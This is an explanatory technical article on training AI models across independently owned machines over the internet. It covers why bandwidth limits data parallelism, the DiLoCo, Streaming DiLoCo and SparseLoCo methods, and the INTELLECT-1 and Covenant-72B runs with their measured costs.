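# Decentralized training and open-weight models behind the AI frontier

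## What decentralized training is, and why slow connections make it hard

Decentralized training is the training of one AI model on machines that have different owners and exchange data over the public internet. Nearly all large models are instead trained by one company in a single building, on thousands of identical chips that run as one computer. Since 2020 a handful of researchers, and later start-ups such as Prime Intellect, Nous Research and Pluralis Research, have tried to train models without such a building. Could such networks keep producing models that anyone may download and that stay only a few generations behind those of the leading companies?

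Decentralized training, open weights and a lag behind the frontier need not go together. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that fix its behavior) anyone may download and run, whether or not its developer also publishes the data and code. DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model, was trained on a single company's cluster. A network can also train a model and keep it closed. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on a Pluralis run, describes an extension of the training system in which nobody can extract the full parameters from a participant's machine. A model of either kind may be far from the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date.

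"Generation" is a loose term. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, puts GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus in the generation before Grok 4, xAI's flagship model in 2025. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, is a rough measure of the gap. It was about 2 × 10²⁵ for the older models and, judging by a comparison in Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, about 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, or about 25 times as much. Newer models have appeared since, so GPT-4's class is now more than one generation old.

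Lag is the time between the first model to reach a given capability and the first open-weight (or network-trained) model to match it. The gap can also be measured in training compute or in benchmark scores, and Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These measures do not convert neatly into one another. By the end of 2025 the largest network runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as Grok 4, according to Epoch AI, but that need not mean a very long lag. Training methods improve, so later developers get more capability from each unit of compute (algorithmic efficiency), and they can also train a model on the outputs of a stronger one (distillation). Epoch AI guesses that networks will not reach frontier compute this decade but will not trail "that far behind". Whether that guess is reasonable depends first on an engineering problem.

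### One step of training

Developers build a language model in two broad phases. The first, pre-training, is a large stage that produces a base model by training on general text. The second, post-training, consists of later stages that shape the base model into something useful. Pre-training repeats the same short cycle, typically hundreds of thousands of times.

In the forward pass the model takes in a batch of text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Comparing these guesses with the actual text yields one number, the loss, which is high when the guesses are poor. The backward pass then runs through the model's layers in reverse and works out, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise or fall if that parameter moved a little. The resulting list of numbers, one per parameter, is the gradient. Finally comes the update,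 which shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form,

θ(new) = θ − η × g

where θ stands for the parameters, g for the gradient and η for a small step size. Then the next batch arrives.

The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. This gives the usual rule of thumb that training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, over the internet on 1 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the figure Epoch AI reports. The rule applies directly to dense models, which use every parameter on every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each token, so only those count toward compute. But the machines still have to keep all the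 parameters in sync, so the amount of data they exchange depends on the model's full size.

### Why the chips must keep exchanging results

The simplest way to share the work is data parallelism. Every node (one participant's machine or group of machines) holds the whole model and trains on different data. With N nodes there are N gradients after each backward pass, and the correct update uses their average:

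g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

No node can compute this average until all the others have sent their gradients. If a node updated its parameters using only its own gradient, they would differ slightly from every other node's after that step. Unless the nodes later synchronized their parameters, training would produce N different models, each trained on a fraction of the text.

Engineers usually carry out the exchange as a "ring all-reduce". N nodes form a circle, and each cuts its gradient into N pieces. On the first lap, the nodes pass partial sums around the ring until each piece is complete at one node. On the second lap, they pass the completed pieces around to all the other nodes. Each node sends 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient, which is roughly twice its size however many nodes take part. Processing more text per step would make exchanges less frequent, but beyond a "critical"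 batch size the extra text adds little to each update. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek v3's batches reached at most 63 million tokens.

All this makes the slowest link expensive. Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that when any part of the exchange is slow, the remaining chips sit idle until it finishes. Utilization is the share of running time that machines spend computing and not waiting for communication, and data-center designers go to great lengths to keep it high. Avraham and colleagues give typical speeds of hundreds of gigabytes per second between chips in one server and tens of gigabytes per second between servers, with delays of a few microseconds. For its Atlanta site, Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) between chips in different racks. (A byte is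 eight bits.)

The public internet is much slower than a data-center network. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), a survey, contrasts data-center networks of over 400 Gbps with the links of under 10 Gbps that decentralized training has to use, and even 10 Gbps is more than a typical household has. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second (Mbps) as a typical home upload speed. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* relays similar measurements from the speed-testing company Ookla for the United States, where the median fixed line reached 68.31 Mbps up and 316.34 Mbps down in the first quarter of 2026. Upload speed is the limit because each node in a ring must send as much as it receives. Microsoft's 800 Gbps is about 13,000 times faster than 60 Mbps. Delays are also longer over the internet, where a round trip takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

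### The 5,000-year calculation

Epoch AI calculates what would happen if someone tried to train a model like DeepSeek v3 over home internet connections using ordinary, unmodified data parallelism. DeepSeek v3 has 671 billion parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In this example, each number in the gradient takes up 32 bits.

- Number of updates: 14.8 trillion tokens ÷ 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000.
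- One exchange: 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ≈ 43 trillion bits. At 60 million bits per second this takes about 716,000 seconds, or 8 days.
- The whole run: 235,000 updates × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days, or about 5,000 years.

That time covers only sending and receiving data, not computing. Repeating the calculation for other links shows how much the time depends on connection speed.

| Link | Speed | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges | Speed taken from |
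|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip to chip across racks, Atlanta | 800 Gbps | 54 seconds | 146 days | Microsoft |
| Enterprise internet line | 10 Gbps | 72 minutes | 32 years | Epoch AI |
| Median US home upload, early 2026 | 68.31 Mbps | 7.3 days | 4,700 years | IEEE ComSoc |
| Typical home upload | 60 Mbps | 8 days | 5,000 years | Epoch AI |

The first row overstates the time in a real data center, where operators spread each copy of the model over many chips, each with its own link. The home rows, if anything, make the home machine look more capable than it is. At 32 bits each, 671 billion parameters fill about 2.7 terabytes, and no consumer graphics card has anywhere near that much memory. One way around the memory limit is pipeline parallelism, in which each node holds some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to the next. But passing these results also creates traffic. In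 the Pluralis case, the results for each small batch come to hundreds of megabits at every transfer between nodes, before Avraham and colleagues compress them.

The 5,000-year figure assumes that nodes exchange everything, at full precision, after every step. A developer can relax each of these assumptions, so the figure is not a forecast. Nodes can train alone for many steps and then send only the accumulated change in their copy of the model, called a pseudo-gradient. They can also round the numbers to fewer bits or send only some of them. Larger models need larger reductions. Epoch AI calculates that with 32-bit gradients and a 60 Mbps connection, an exchange stays under ten minutes only for models of up to about 600 million parameters. Epoch AI is still optimistic that bandwidth will not cap decentralized runs any time soon, but it acknowledges that many of the remedies have not been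 tested at scale or in combination, and that they reduce quality somewhat.

### Unequal machines and dishonest participants

Faster connections alone would not be enough, because the machines in a decentralized network differ from one another and come and go. Hardware fails in data centers too. Avraham and colleagues recount that Meta's Llama 3 run, on 16,384 chips, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Because Meta owned the cluster, it could use the standard remedy of swapping in a spare, returning to the last saved copy of the model and continuing. In an open network, participants may leave every few minutes. Standard training software fixes the list of participants at the start, so when one disappears during an exchange, the rest wait until the operation times out and the job ends. If the run had to restart after each departure, it would hardly advance.

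Differences in speed cause problems even when no node leaves. If every node gets an equal share of the work, they all move at the pace of the slowest, and a node with too little memory for its share cannot take part. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) warn in *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Collaborations* that in systems built for identical machines, a single participant with a slow connection can cut training speed by orders of magnitude.

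Participants can also cheat by sending made-up gradients to collect credit for work they never did, or harmful ones to spoil the model. Plain averaging gives no protection, since one node can shift the average by any amount if it reports large enough numbers. A closed group can vet its members, as Diskin and colleagues did in their experiments by using a list of approved participants. A permissionless network, which anyone who follows the protocol can join without approval, has to detect bad work by other means.

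Epoch AI believes that neither unreliable machines nor cheating will ultimately prevent training at scale. Existing systems that route work around slow or missing nodes support its view on unreliable machines. It offers no comparable argument about cheating, so that part of its judgment deserves less confidence.

### One company with several sites is a different case

Large companies also train models across distant sites, but their success is not necessarily evidence that volunteer networks can do the same. Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, roughly 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, to work on one training job. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-center buildings, and that the chipmaker Nvidia tested a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. Epoch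 AI calls these arrangements "decentralized" too. In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) argue that "distributed" should mean one coordinator using many sites, and "decentralized" should mean that a community provides the computing power. They also require that no central body coordinate a decentralized run, but concede that no training protocol has fully achieved this. A more practical test is whether the computers have different owners and connect over the public internet.

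The companies have private fiber, which the decentralized networks lack. Microsoft connects its sites with dedicated cables and says it has deployed 120,000 miles of them. Epoch AI sketches a much larger system, with 23 sites in the eastern United States drawing a total of 10 gigawatts and connected by a 4,800 km ring. It would train a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion. Each batch would take about 5 seconds to process, and Epoch AI allows a quarter of a second for the exchange, so waiting would add at most 5% to the run. Light needs only about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fiber. The main requirement is bandwidth of about 6 petabits per second between neighboring sites, a hundred million times a 60 Mbps upload. Yet the whole fiber network would cost around $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

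So distance is a fairly minor obstacle for a company that can lay its own cable. The company also owns all the machines, can make them alike, and has no reason to suspect their operators of cheating. A successful training run over private fiber is therefore weak evidence of what strangers with home connections could do.

### The volunteer experiments of 2020–2021

Volunteer-computing projects such as Folding@home, which simulates proteins, had long used people's spare machines for jobs that split into independent pieces. Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, proposed training a neural network in a similar way. Their design, Learning@home, spread many small sub-networks ("experts") over volunteers' PCs, sent each input to a few experts, and left out any that failed to respond. They assumed 100 Mbps home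 connections and expected 5–20% of computers to fail at least once a day. The approach remained largely untested in practice. Diskin and colleagues observe that it had run only in simulated conditions, and *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) puts its largest practical demonstration at 257 million parameters, with no defense against dishonest nodes.

Diskin and colleagues then tried it with volunteers, using data parallelism and very large batches so that devices exchanged gradients less often. Forty volunteers with 91 devices, helped by 16 cloud chips from the organizers, trained a Bengali language model called sahajBERT in eight days. That was 1.8 times as fast as the team's baseline of eight data-center chips. SahajBERT scored 92.0% on a news-classification test, against 90.1% for XLM-R Large, a far bigger multilingual model trained on five hundred data-center chips, though sahajBERT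 did slightly worse at recognizing names. But sahajBERT had only 17 million parameters, because its design reuses the same ones in every layer. By Epoch AI's formula, one full exchange of its gradient over a 60 Mbps line takes about 18 seconds, while DeepSeek v3 has nearly 40,000 times as many parameters.

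## INTELLECT-1: full copies of a model that synchronize rarely

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), a training method that doesn't need an exchange after every update. Those exchanges are why the 5,000-year figure is so large. A year later Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, which the company says was the first 10-billion-parameter model trained on a network spread across the globe.

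### A round of DiLoCo

*DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) keeps the layout of data parallelism but changes how often the nodes exchange results. One round goes as follows.

1. Every node starts from the same parameters, θ(old).
2. Each node trains alone for H "inner" steps. It uses its own optimizer, AdamW, a standard method that adapts the step size to each parameter. The copies drift apart.
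3. Each node subtracts its new parameters from the shared starting point. For node i this gives the pseudo-gradient Δᵢ = θ(old) − θᵢ.
4. The nodes average their pseudo-gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_N) / N.
5. An "outer" step applies the average to θ(old), and every node begins the next round from the result.

In its simplest form the outer step is

θ(new) = θ(old) − η × Δ

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00 and two nodes move it to 0.80 and 0.90. The pseudo-gradients are 0.20 and 0.10, their average is 0.15, and with η = 1 the new value is 0.85, which is just the average of the two copies. Douillard and colleagues found that this plain averaging worked poorly. They got the best results with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total v of past movement and so goes further in directions that persist from round to round:

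v(new) = μ × v(old) + Δ
θ(new) = θ(old) − η × (Δ + μ × v(new))

Here μ, typically 0.9, sets how slowly past movement fades. A pseudo-gradient combines hundreds of small steps into one difference. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) points out that this difference is generally not the gradient of any function. The case for DiLoCo therefore rests mostly on experiments.

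A run of S steps now needs only S/H exchanges instead of S. Each exchange is as large as before, so H = 500 cuts total traffic 500-fold. In the DeepSeek v3 example, 235,000 exchanges become 470. At 8 days each over a home connection, they would take about 10 years, or about two and a half if the nodes also rounded each number from 32 bits to 8. Both are still too slow to be useful.

In their main test, Douillard and colleagues trained a model with 150 million parameters on 8 nodes for 128 rounds of 500 steps. It reached a perplexity (a measure derived from the loss, where lower is better) of 15.02. Ordinary data parallelism, with the same compute and amount of text, reached 15.30. Making eight times as many updates one after another gave a better result, 14.72, but took eight times as long. Perplexity was 2.9% higher when the nodes synchronized every 1,000 steps than when they did so every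 50. The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters, so it remained unclear whether the method would work at a useful size.

### Forty-two days on three continents

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a training run that lasted from October 10 to November 22, 2024. Training on 1 trillion tokens took 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/8,000 of the estimate for Grok 4. The run began with 4 nodes and grew to 14, each a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips, so at most 112 chips worked at once. Thirty companies and individuals supplied the machines.

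The training ran on servers in up to eight data centers, not on home computers, over links of 500 Mbps to 4 Gbps. The team chose a cautious H of 100 and sent pseudo-gradients as 8-bit numbers, which together cut traffic 400-fold (100 × 4). Nodes still added the numbers at 32 bits to keep rounding errors from building up.

A round took about 38 minutes of computing. Sources differ on how long the exchange then took. Epoch AI gives 7 minutes. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), a report on a later run that sent only a small part of each pseudo-gradient, gives 8.3 minutes. Jaghouar and colleagues themselves publish several figures, depending on where the nodes were.

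| Exchange time | Utilization, with 38 minutes of computing | What the figure describes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 min | 96% | Median, United States only | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| 6.4 min | 86% | Median, United States and Europe | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| 7 min | 84% | The run in general | Epoch AI |
| 7.8 min | 83% | Median, three continents | Jaghouar and colleagues |
| 8.3 min | 82% | Average at the peak of about 14 nodes | Lidin and colleagues |
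| 10 min | 79% | Average, three continents | Jaghouar and colleagues |

The disagreement matters little, since all the figures for the worldwide network's waiting time are between 16% and 21%. But the technical report also claims that communication took only 2–10% of training time, and of these configurations only the American one is in that range.

Connection speed still set a limit. In one exchange, each node had to send about 2 × 10 billion × 8 bits = 160 billion bits, which takes a little over 5 minutes at 500 Mbps. At 60 Mbps it would take 44 minutes, longer than the computing. A household with eight H100s on that connection would have left them idle more than half the time.

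Utilization also leaves out other stops. Whenever a node joined, the rest paused for 30 to 60 minutes while it downloaded the current model. The team had tried letting the other nodes keep training, but saw small jumps in the new nodes' loss. Jaghouar and colleagues place step 74,700 at about 80% of the run, which implies roughly 930 rounds. At 38 minutes of computing and about 8 of synchronizing per round, those rounds fill only about 30 of the 42 days. Pauses and restarts probably account for much of the rest.

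A node leaving during the run caused less trouble than it would in standard training software. Each node sent a signal every two seconds, and the system dropped any node that sent none for six seconds. If a node failed during an exchange, the others repeated the exchange without it. This worked when one node left at a time, but when 4 of 12 disappeared at once, training became unstable and the team went back to a saved copy of the model. The run also didn't test how the system would handle dishonest participants, because Prime Intellect approved its contributors in advance.

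### What the model could do

Epoch AI estimates from published test results that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its Capabilities Index, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same period that was trained with a similar amount of compute. Epoch AI concludes that the rare, rounded exchanges reduced quality only modestly. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because the Qwen model specializes in coding and the two developers used different data. INTELLECT-1 is also nearly seven times as large, so it takes far more compute to run for about the same ability. Its makers could have trained a smaller model on more text with the same compute, and a later DiLoCo run could avoid this disadvantage by doing so.

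Comparisons with older models trained in data centers give similar results. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%, Jaghouar and colleagues report 37.5% for INTELLECT-1. Meta's LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B, also trained on 1 trillion tokens, scored 35.1% and 46.9%. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, INTELLECT-1 scored 72.3% and both LLaMA models did better. When Lidin and colleagues retested INTELLECT-1, it trailed LLaMA-2-7B on all seven tests, although LLaMA-2-7B was trained with about 1.4 times as much compute. Isolating the effect of decentralized training would require training the same model on the same text in one data center, but Jaghouar and colleagues compare INTELLECT-1 only with other developers' models.

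Post-training raised INTELLECT-1's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 8.1% to 38.6%. Part of the post-training was distillation from Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger open-weight model that Meta had trained in a data center, so the useful version of INTELLECT-1 already relied on a large company's model. Prime Intellect relied on an existing model even more in *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a network run that applied reinforcement learning to one.

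### The price of adding nodes

Fourteen nodes are very few for a network meant to approach the frontier, and DiLoCo becomes less efficient as nodes join. If the total batch size stays fixed, each node processes a smaller share of the batch at every step, which makes its updates noisier. Charles and colleagues measured the effect on models with 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, using 1, 2, 4 and 8 nodes and an exchange every 30 steps. For a given model size, all runs used the same amount of text. With 8 nodes, the final loss was 3.9% higher than under ordinary data parallelism for the smallest model, but only 1.1% higher for the 2.4-billion-parameter model. With 2 nodes, the 2.4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than under ordinary data parallelism.

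Making up for even a small increase in loss takes a lot of compute, because loss falls slowly as models grow. At 2.4 billion parameters, going from 1 DiLoCo node to 8 raised the loss by about 1.5%. According to the fitted curves, a model would have to be about 16% larger to make up for that. Developers usually increase the training text in proportion to the model's size, so compute grows with the square of the size, and the larger model would need about 35% more.

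Epoch AI puts the cost of going from 1 to 8 nodes somewhat higher, at 1.5 times the compute, and "naively" extrapolates to 6 times at 10,000 nodes. The second figure follows from the first if every further eightfold increase multiplies the cost by 1.5 again:

log₈(10,000) ≈ 4.43, and 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

Charles and colleagues also fit a single formula to all their runs. With P parameters and N nodes, the loss is

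L ≈ 19.2 × P^(−0.0985) × N^(0.0116)

To hold L constant as N grows, P must grow as N^0.118. Compute scales as P², so it must grow as N^0.236. This compute requirement is higher than Epoch AI's. The table applies the same kind of extrapolation to all three starting points.

| Starting point | 8 nodes | 10,000 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Measured losses at 2.4 billion parameters | 1.35× | about 4× |
| Epoch AI's estimate | 1.5× | about 6× |
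| Single formula from Charles and colleagues | 1.6× | about 9× |

The real uncertainty is wider than this range. The data stop at 8 nodes, and 10,000 is 1,250 times as many. The measurements used H = 30, while a network with slow links would benefit from 100 or 500. The single formula also assumes that the relative penalty is the same at every model size, although the measured penalty shrank as models grew. If the penalty kept shrinking, it could be much lower for a very large model, but there are signs that it may not. Charles and colleagues also fitted a separate curve for each number of nodes. These curves imply that training on 4 nodes should match ordinary training at about 4 billion parameters and beat it at 10 billion. When the team trained models of those sizes, 4 nodes did 0.18% and 0.29% worse.

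In the original DiLoCo experiments, Douillard and colleagues gave every node a fixed number of steps, so more nodes meant more total compute. Going from 8 nodes to 64 lowered perplexity only from 15.02 to 14.96. By Epoch AI's rule, the eightfold increase in nodes should have been worth more than five times the compute. Some of the shortfall is probably unrelated to DiLoCo, since a model with 150 million parameters gains little from very large batches however the machines are connected, but 6 times is still not a safe upper limit.

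If the true figure is close to 6, large networks remain worthwhile. Ten thousand nodes would do the work of about 1,700 perfectly efficient ones, and each doubling would still add about 75% to useful compute. Organizers can also reduce the loss by using fewer, larger nodes, since a node can be a whole cluster. A thousand chips count as 10 nodes if they are spread across ten data centers, but as 1,000 if each is in a separate home. The efficiency loss therefore favors networks of small data centers over networks of volunteers.

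### Sending the model in pieces

DiLoCo reduces total traffic but still sends it in bursts, and every node waits while they exchange all the parameters. In *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025) spread out the traffic by dividing the model into fragments of a few layers and synchronizing each on its own schedule. With two fragments and H = 100, for example, one synchronizes at steps 100, 200 and 300, and the other at steps 150, 250 and 350. Nodes keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the averaged fragment arrives a few steps late, each node blends it with its local version. The nodes also send each number in 4 bits, half as many as INTELLECT-1 used, and the team found no loss of quality from this.

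In simulations, Douillard and colleagues found that models with 1 to 100 billion parameters could keep chips busy 95% of the time on links of 1 to 5 Gbps, while ordinary data parallelism would need 100 to 300 Gbps. Larger models do not necessarily need faster links, because each step takes longer to compute and leaves more time for sending data. The actual training runs were much smaller, with 2 nodes and at most 4 billion parameters. In INTELLECT-1, the same idea could remove most of the 7-minute wait by sending data during the 38 minutes of computing. Epoch AI estimates that this would allow a model twice as large to be trained with four times the compute over the same connections.

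But 1 to 5 Gbps is still 17 to 80 times a typical home upload speed. Charles and colleagues simulated the original DiLoCo for a model the size of DeepSeek v3. Even with an exchange only every 300 steps, it needed 1.7 Gbps to keep the chips busy half the time.

Streaming DiLoCo also requires all nodes to stay in step, so a slow or broken one delays the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team at Google, April 2026) removes that requirement. Each group of chips, or "learner", trains at its own pace and exchanges fragments with a central synchronizer. The synchronizer can proceed once it has received fragments from a minimum number of learners, which can be just one, and it gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. Learners that miss an update catch up later.

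Synchronizing without the slower learners can damage the model. The team tested this on eight learners running two generations of Google's chips at different speeds. When the synchronizer waited for all eight, the system spent 84% of its time on useful work. When it moved on after one learner reported, that share rose to 100%, but the average score on image tests fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding a short grace period for slower learners brought the score back to 37.0 with no loss of working time.

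To test larger disruptions, Decoupled DiLoCo simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one failed about every 26 seconds. With eight learners, 88% of chip time was productive, compared with 58% for data parallelism that continues with fewer chips after a failure and adds chips back later. The resulting 5-billion-parameter models scored almost the same on text. In tests without failures, Decoupled DiLoCo also matched ordinary training at up to 9 billion parameters.

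This is good evidence that unreliable and unequal machines need not stall a run, which was a weakness of INTELLECT-1. It is weaker evidence about open networks, because the experiments used Google's own chips and data-center network, with simulated failures, no dishonest participants and at most 16 learners. An open network would also need someone to run the central synchronizer.

None of these methods eases the memory limit on home machines, because every node still holds a complete copy of the model. According to Douillard and colleagues, a model with 100 billion parameters and its inner optimizer's records take up 1,117 gigabytes.

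## Covenant-72B: compressed updates from participants nobody vetted

The start-up Covenant AI released Covenant-72B in March 2026. The model has about seven times as many parameters as INTELLECT-1. Every node still held a complete copy of the model, so a participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, data-center chips one generation newer than the H100. The nodes sent only a small part of each pseudo-gradient. Anyone with suitable machines could join without approval and earn cryptocurrency for useful work.

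### Sending one value in 64

The training method was SparseLoCo, which Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues describe in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). As in DiLoCo, nodes synchronize only after many steps (30 in this run), but each sends only part of its pseudo-gradient. Node i makes three calculations:

Δᵢ = θ(old) − θᵢ
sᵢ = Q(Top-k(β × eᵢ + Δᵢ))
eᵢ(new) = β × eᵢ + Δᵢ − sᵢ

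Here Δᵢ is the pseudo-gradient, sᵢ is the message the node sends, and eᵢ is an "error-feedback" buffer that holds whatever the node has not sent yet. Top-k divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and keeps the k values in each block that are furthest from zero. In this run k was 64. Q rounds each of these values to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. Every node then averages the messages and applies the result:

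θ(new) = θ(old) − α × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_N) / N

The buffer makes such heavy pruning workable. Suppose local training moves one parameter by 0.10 every round, too little to rank among the 64 largest changes in its block. With β = 0.95, the buffered value grows from 0.10 to 0.195 to 0.285, and would approach 2.0 if the node never sent it. The node therefore eventually sends a small but persistent change, while changes that keep reversing direction mostly cancel out. In their report on the run, Lidin and colleagues say this allows heavy pruning "without information loss". That slightly overstates the result, because each unsent change fades by 5% per round and loses half its weight in about 14 rounds.

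The buffer also replaces DiLoCo's outer momentum. Sarfi and colleagues tested this by training 512-million-parameter models on 8 nodes. DiLoCo reached a loss of 2.76 with momentum and 2.87 without it. Pruning the pseudo-gradients while keeping the shared momentum worked badly, possibly because momentum kept pushing the few large values already sent. At the density used for Covenant-72B, sending the largest values gave a loss of 2.74, while sending the same number of values chosen at random gave 3.05. Rounding to 2 bits did no measurable harm, but rounding to 1 bit ruined the model.

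The compression ratio follows from the block size. A receiving node needs the position of each value within its block, and 12 bits are enough to number the 4,096 positions.

- Uncompressed block: 4,096 values × 32 bits = 131,072 bits.
- Compressed block: 64 values × (2 + 12) bits = 896 bits.
- Ratio: 131,072 ÷ 896 ≈ 146.

This matches the "more than 146×" that Lidin and colleagues report. Most of each message consists of positions, which small blocks keep short, since a position within the whole model would take 37 bits. The 32-bit baseline is generous, and compared with the 8-bit numbers that INTELLECT-1 sent, the compression is about 37-fold.

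The reduction is also mostly in uploads. In INTELLECT-1's ring, each node received about 16 bits per parameter at each exchange, however many nodes took part. In Covenant-72B, each node uploaded its message once, to cloud storage, and downloaded everyone else's. With 20 nodes, each downloaded 19 × 14/64 ≈ 4.2 bits per parameter at each exchange. Because Covenant-72B exchanged every 30 steps and INTELLECT-1 every 100, the download per parameter per step was almost the same in both runs. The upload, usually the bottleneck on home connections, was about 22 times smaller. But the download grows with every node that joins. At around 75 nodes it would be as large as in an 8-bit ring exchange, and at 1,000 nodes each participant would download 2 terabytes per round. Sarfi and colleagues suggest adding messages together on the way, which could reduce the download.

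### What the pruning costs

Sarfi and colleagues report that SparseLoCo can beat DiLoCo while sending far less data, but the result depends on how much each node sends. The table gives final losses for their 512-million-parameter models. Ordinary data parallelism reached a loss of 2.69.

| Nodes | Steps between exchanges | DiLoCo | SparseLoCo, sending 1.56% of values | SparseLoCo, best share tested |
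|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 15 | 2.76 | 2.74 | 2.70 |
| 16 | 15 | 2.77 | 2.76 | 2.74 |
| 16 | 50 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.80 |
| 32 | 50 | 2.93 | 3.00 | 2.88 |

In the Covenant-72B run, up to 20 nodes each sent 64 of every 4,096 values, or 1.56%, every 30 steps. These settings fall between one in which SparseLoCo did slightly better than DiLoCo and one in which it did worse. With 16 nodes and 50 steps between exchanges, the best result required sending 12.5% of the values, eight times Covenant-72B's share. The small experiments therefore don't establish that this run lost less quality than DiLoCo would have, but they do suggest that it lost some compared with training in one data center. The penalty may be smaller for a large model, as it was for DiLoCo, but the largest controlled comparison used models of only 2 billion parameters. In that comparison, SparseLoCo with 16 nodes sending 6.25% of the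 values reached a loss of 2.36, compared with 2.37 for DiLoCo and 2.34 for ordinary training.

### The run

Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all of it web text. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, training took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1 and about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4. Lidin and colleagues capped each round at 20 contributing nodes, and the average was 16.9. At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. The actual number may be higher because the count is based on blockchain registration slots, which can change hands.

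Each round had 20 minutes of computing and, on average, 70 seconds of communication. The final model came from round 6,190, so training must have taken at least 91 days. Participation was open, but a small team of organizers steered the run and had to intervene along the way. Fewer nodes took part than they had planned for, so they held the learning rate (the size of each node's training steps) constant for 13,500 steps to extend the schedule. Later, when the loss stopped improving, they cut the outer step α from 1 to 0.65.

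In December 2025 Epoch AI put the throughput of Templar, Covenant AI's training network, at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data center. But the 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Covenant-72B over 91 days average only about 6 × 10¹⁶ per second, which would put the network several thousand times below such a data center. Epoch AI's figure may reflect the machines' capacity rather than the computation that went into training the model.

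### The 70 seconds

Lidin and colleagues report 94.5% utilization, or 20 minutes of computation out of every 21 minutes and 10 seconds. They say this assumes that nodes never exceed 110 Mbps up and 500 Mbps down, but at those speeds the updates would take longer to transfer than the remaining 70 seconds. At 14/64 of a bit per parameter, one update is about 15.9 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes. Uploading it at 110 Mbps takes about 145 seconds, and downloading 19 others at 500 Mbps takes another 10 minutes.

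The number seems to come from Sarfi and colleagues, who measured 70 seconds in a test with a 70-billion-parameter model, 20 nodes and the same two speeds. They don't explain it either, and it doesn't fit the other stated figures. Better packing of the positions can't account for the difference, because even at the theoretical minimum of 7.36 bits per position the upload would take 97 seconds. Nodes also can't start sending early, because the update doesn't exist until the computing ends.

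If the two speeds were real limits, utilization would have been between 62% and 66%. Completing an exchange in 70 seconds requires at least 230 Mbps up and 4.3 Gbps down. Servers with eight B200s are often in data centers with such connections, so the 70-second figure could well be right for the run itself. In that case, it is poor evidence that the method works over slower connections. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) describes the participants as using home internet connections, which is hard to believe given the hardware. Open participation is of limited use to people who can't afford what the run requires.

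### Paying for updates that lower the loss

INTELLECT-1's organizers had approved every contributor, but Covenant AI did not vet participants and instead used a system called Gauntlet to tell useful updates from worthless ones. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi et al., 2025) describes how Gauntlet works and its first use, training a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

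Gauntlet relies on a validator, a participant who checks the others' work. The validator takes a node's update, applies a small step of it to its own copy of the model, and measures the loss on some text before and after:

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − b × sᵢ, D)

D is a random sample of training text and b is a small step size. If the loss is 2.500 before the update and 2.498 after, the update scores 0.002. An update that makes the model worse gets a negative score. Scoring an update this way takes much less computation than repeating the node's training, and the node doesn't have to follow a fixed recipe. A participant who finds a way to produce better updates earns more.

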